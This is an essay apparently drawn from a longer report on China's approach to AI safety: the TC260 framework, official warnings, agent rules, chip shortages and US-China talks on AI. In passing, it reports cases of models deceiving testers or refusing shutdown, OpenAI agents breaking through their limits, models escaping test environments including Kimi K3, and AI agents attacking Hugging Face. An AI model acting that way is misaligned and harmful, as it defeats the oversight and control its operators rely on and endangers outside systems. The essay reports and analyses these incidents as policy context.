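On 14 September, the day the Foreign Ministry criticised "threat narratives", the Chinese standards committee TC260 published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that research institutes and companies helped write it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. The committee had published earlier versions in 2024 and 2025, so version 3.0 was not a hurried reply to Amodei's essay, which had appeared two days earlier.

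The framework isn't law. Wen Yuheng, who studies AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, called it "not mandatory" but said regulators may follow it when overseeing AI products, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). Its contents could become binding later. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (2026), an article on the South Korean news site OhmyNews, describes how Chinese frameworks become national standards, then rules for each industry, and finally companies' own procedures.

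Its warning about recursive self-improvement is part of a long list of risks. The committee also examined cases of models that deceived their testers or refused commands to shut down. The biggest structural change from version 2.0 is a separate treatment of agents and robots. The new version says operators should give each agent its own identity and only the access it needs, and a person should approve high-risk actions. Operators should also cancel a retired agent's credentials and shut down anything still running.

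These controls would have helped with some of what went wrong at OpenAI in July. Investigators could have traced messages more easily if each agent had a fixed identity, and tighter access might have kept the agents off their shared message board. But those agents broke through the limits around them, and permissions only work while the software enforcing them is secure.

Companies should also build safety into every stage of a product's life, from design to retirement. State broadcaster CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) describes three layers of checking: companies assess themselves, outsiders verify the results, and regulators re-examine a sample. An official at one of the internet regulator's technical centres said routine testing was still incomplete, including tests for contaminated training data and hidden back doors in open-source components. None of these accounts mentions a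 limit on how fast developers may improve their models.

The committee's idea of danger is also broader than Amodei's. OhmyNews reports that the committee's list includes threats to ideological security, damage to cultural diversity, and supply chains cut off by other countries' export controls. Amodei considers these controls a safety measure, so the two countries would begin any negotiation disagreeing about whether export controls reduce danger or add to it.

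### Official warnings and binding rules

Premier Li Qiang, China's second most senior leader, warned in June about losing control of AI. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, called for vigilance about frontier models that escape their test environments and attack outside systems. Wang's description closely matches what OpenAI's agents had done. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes the remarks.

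In mid-November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a stronger warning about an "intelligence explosion" in which AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. In the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that the China analyst Matt Sheehan knew of no stronger language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The *Qiushi* article didn't call for a slowdown, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view, but it makes the subject safer for other officials to discuss.

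Official opinion varies. Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, reports in its newsletter *AI Safety in China #24* that a major state-affiliated think tank, in an earlier report, ranked loss of control over artificial general intelligence as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term. Some officials also mean something different by AI security. Chen Yixin, the state security minister, wrote in September that advanced American models could threaten China's critical infrastructure. A minister with that worry might want stronger Chinese models for defence.

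The binding rules are narrower than the warnings. In May three government bodies named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents and required developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. The Standard reports that China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Concordia AI's founder, Brian Tse, said would be the first in the world.

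China still has no comprehensive AI law. Legislators added a clause on AI when they revised the Cybersecurity Law, but it created no new legal requirements, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. Experts had written draft AI laws by October 2026. The drafts show what some scholars want but don't commit the government to anything.

Chinese law already controls the release of some models more strictly than American federal law does. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. These rules grew out of China's control of information, and they exempt research that is not offered to the public. A laboratory could therefore train a dangerous model and use it internally without an assessment or filing. The attack on Hugging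 Face began at that stage, before public release. The September framework covers development as well as release, but it is only guidance.

Outsiders would also struggle to learn whether a Chinese laboratory had held a model back. Colville explains in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but don't have to tell the public. Many laboratories withhold details of their safety tests. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, kept a public list of software weaknesses that its GLM-5.3 model had found, then removed the list and said future findings would go through state databases.

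Chinese technical papers describe agents that exploited network access or crashed internal systems, but none reports an escape from a properly secured test environment. The lack of such reports is weak evidence that escapes haven't happened. In August, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 got past a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute, according to researchers cited in The Standard.

### Spreading AI through the economy

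The government's main AI policy, the "AI Plus" plan issued by the State Council, China's cabinet, in August 2025, aims to spread AI throughout society. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, 2026) describes the intended result as a flywheel, in which new technology creates uses that lead to more new technology. The academy wants safety built into this process so that growth can continue. On this view, safety work supports rapid adoption and is no reason to delay it.

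Public opinion gives the government little reason to change its policy. In a 2024 Ipsos survey published in Stanford University's AI Index, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The Chinese respondents were probably more urban and better educated than the country as a whole, and they answered before AI agents became common. Job losses could change their minds. In its 2025 framework, TC260 predicted "a significant decline in demand for traditional labor" (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

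Open-weight models fit the same policy, because any business can download and adapt them. In July, Xi endorsed "open source and openness" in a speech in Shanghai. ASPI's *AI Under Heaven—01*, a newsletter from an Australian think tank, cautions that the phrase is a political slogan that dates from 2017 and covers much more than releasing model weights. Days after the speech, Alibaba nevertheless announced that its Qwen-3.8 model would be open, although it had kept Qwen-3.7 closed.

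Openness has had some safety benefits. After the July attack, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, to analyse the intrusion because more restricted American models were less useful. But a government that relies on open release would have trouble joining a pause, because people would keep improving the models already published.

The companies have taken some smaller precautions. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* records a staged release of GLM-5.3, limits on Kimi's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and a new safety department at ByteDance. These steps make particular models less dangerous without delaying the next ones.

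Chinese companies' ambitions also go well beyond useful applications. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies have begun to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. If so, they may see self-improvement as a cheaper way to do research and miss the danger that worries Amodei. But a stronger belief in superintelligence wouldn't necessarily make them more careful, since their American rivals talked about it for years and kept building.

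### Slowed by a shortage of chips

Chinese developers may already be moving more slowly than they would like, because a shortage of compute limits how many ideas they can test. The Institute for Progress estimates that the top American laboratories have 16 times as much compute, which would let them run 16 trials of a given size in the time a Chinese competitor needs for one.

The spread of AI makes this shortage worse. A chip that runs an agent in a factory can't train a new model at the same time, so AI Plus competes with frontier research for the same hardware. American companies also have to divide their chips between customers and research, but they have far more of them.

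New American restrictions may widen the gap, depending on how well they are enforced. On 16 November the US Commerce Department limited China's access to advanced chips rented in overseas data centres. If Chinese laboratories lost a third of their compute (a hypothetical figure), the Institute for Progress estimate implies that they would fall about two months further behind, not counting any gains from copying.

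China has also passed up some chips it could have bought. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes "a paucity of orders" for Nvidia's H200, the best chip China can legally buy, while Chinese companies try to build their own. He had an interest in playing down the sales, but his account fits Beijing's instruction in January to hold off on buying the chips. A government that expected the race to end within two years would probably buy every chip it could get. Beijing seems willing to accept slower progress while China works toward independence.

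None of this is restraint for the sake of safety. A laboratory that is short of chips may release models at the same pace as a careful one, but it will speed up as soon as more chips arrive. A careful laboratory could also move compute from capabilities to safety research, whereas a shortage leaves less for both.

### What the talks have produced

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in 2024. Carnegie Endowment (2026) attributes the talks' failure to different expectations. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted to lift export controls. The two governments agreed in May 2026 to try again, and Bessent suggested talks could begin within four to eight weeks, according to Concordia AI.

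After Trump and Xi met in September, the American side announced a channel for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, so the American name doesn't show that either government plans to discuss machines far more capable than people.

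The next exchange was due by November. Sputnik's *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide* (2026), published on 20 November, links to an 11 November item in which the treasury secretary apparently announced a new AI dialogue between the two countries. This is weak evidence that officials had met, and no public record shows either country using the incident channel.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November, around the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI shouldn't act autonomously in major military operations. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) also quotes him as saying that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes".

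The Chinese account was less specific. Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Xinhua's version in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the military agreement doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it. Officials still have to decide what counts as a major operation, and whether a commander who approves a machine's recommendation in a few seconds has really made the decision.

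Even a clear military rule wouldn't slow frontier development, because a country can keep people in charge of its weapons while it builds more capable models as fast as it can. Bessent made the same distinction when he said the agreement had nothing to do with competition and the United States "must stay ahead". He also blamed Chinese models for any AI-based attack, though American models had carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

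### Is China racing, or would it hold back?

People who study Chinese policy draw different conclusions from this record. Some think China is racing for superintelligence and discusses safety mainly to gain an advantage. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, wants a narrow dialogue backed by strict export controls and predicts that Beijing "will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety." One analyst quoted in Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) thinks China used the earlier talks mainly to gather information about the United States.

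Others think the leadership puts applications first. The editor's introduction to Di, in *China's AI Strategy*, contrasts an American pursuit of superintelligence with a more pragmatic Chinese focus on particular uses. But it also calls Xi's belief that AI can fix all of China's problems no less messianic than the American pursuit, so a government that puts applications first may still be in a great hurry.

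The third possibility is that China would restrain itself if the United States did too. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that some people in China want Washington, if it is truly worried about frontier AI, to strengthen its own rules first. This demand could be a sincere condition or a convenient way to refuse.

| Reading | Evidence for it | Evidence that fits badly |
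|---|---|---|
| China is racing for superintelligence | Laboratories openly pursue AGI and self-improving models | Few orders for H200 chips; no concerted effort to pool the country's compute |
| Applications come first | AI Plus; open models; rules aimed at agents already in use | The *Qiushi* warning; the ambitions of the leading laboratories |
| China would hold back if others did | Xi's remarks on human control; official warnings about loss of control | No reported Chinese offer to limit frontier development |

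The applications-first reading fits the Chinese government's conduct best, though some Chinese companies act more as if they are in a race. If a laboratory showed that self-improvement worked, officials who had ignored the race might quickly decide to join it. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* says Chinese officials have raised AI safety for discussion but "haven't made up their mind" about it. That would explain why they can publish a warning about human survival without changing the pace of development.

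The evidence is weakest on mutual restraint, because nobody has tested it. Trump has refused to slow American companies down, so China has never had to decide how to respond to an American slowdown. In the simple game of racing and pausing, a country that fears catastrophe and a country that doesn't will both race if they expect their rival to race. China's refusal to slow down unilaterally therefore doesn't show whether it fears catastrophe.

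If China had more chips, where they went would help show whether Beijing was racing for superintelligence or putting applications first. It would look much more like a race if Beijing gathered the new chips in one or two laboratories for very large training runs. Evidence that most of them went to factories, hospitals and ordinary businesses would support the applications-first reading.

To test mutual restraint, the United States would have to offer a limit that also bound its own companies, such as the waiting period that Amodei proposes. The offer shouldn't ease export controls. If China accepted safety rules in exchange for chips, nobody could tell whether it wanted the rules or the chips, and it could keep the chips after breaking the rules. A government that puts applications first might accept a limit on giant training runs alone, because it would lose little. If China also accepted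 a limit that delayed useful agents, and let inspectors check compliance, that would be much better evidence that it would make sacrifices for safety.

A smaller test, which doesn't require a new offer, is whom China sends to the talks. The analyst in Axios suggested watching this because Beijing often sent diplomats without technical knowledge to the earlier ones. Engineers and safety researchers could at least work out what counts as an AI incident and what each government would have to tell the other.
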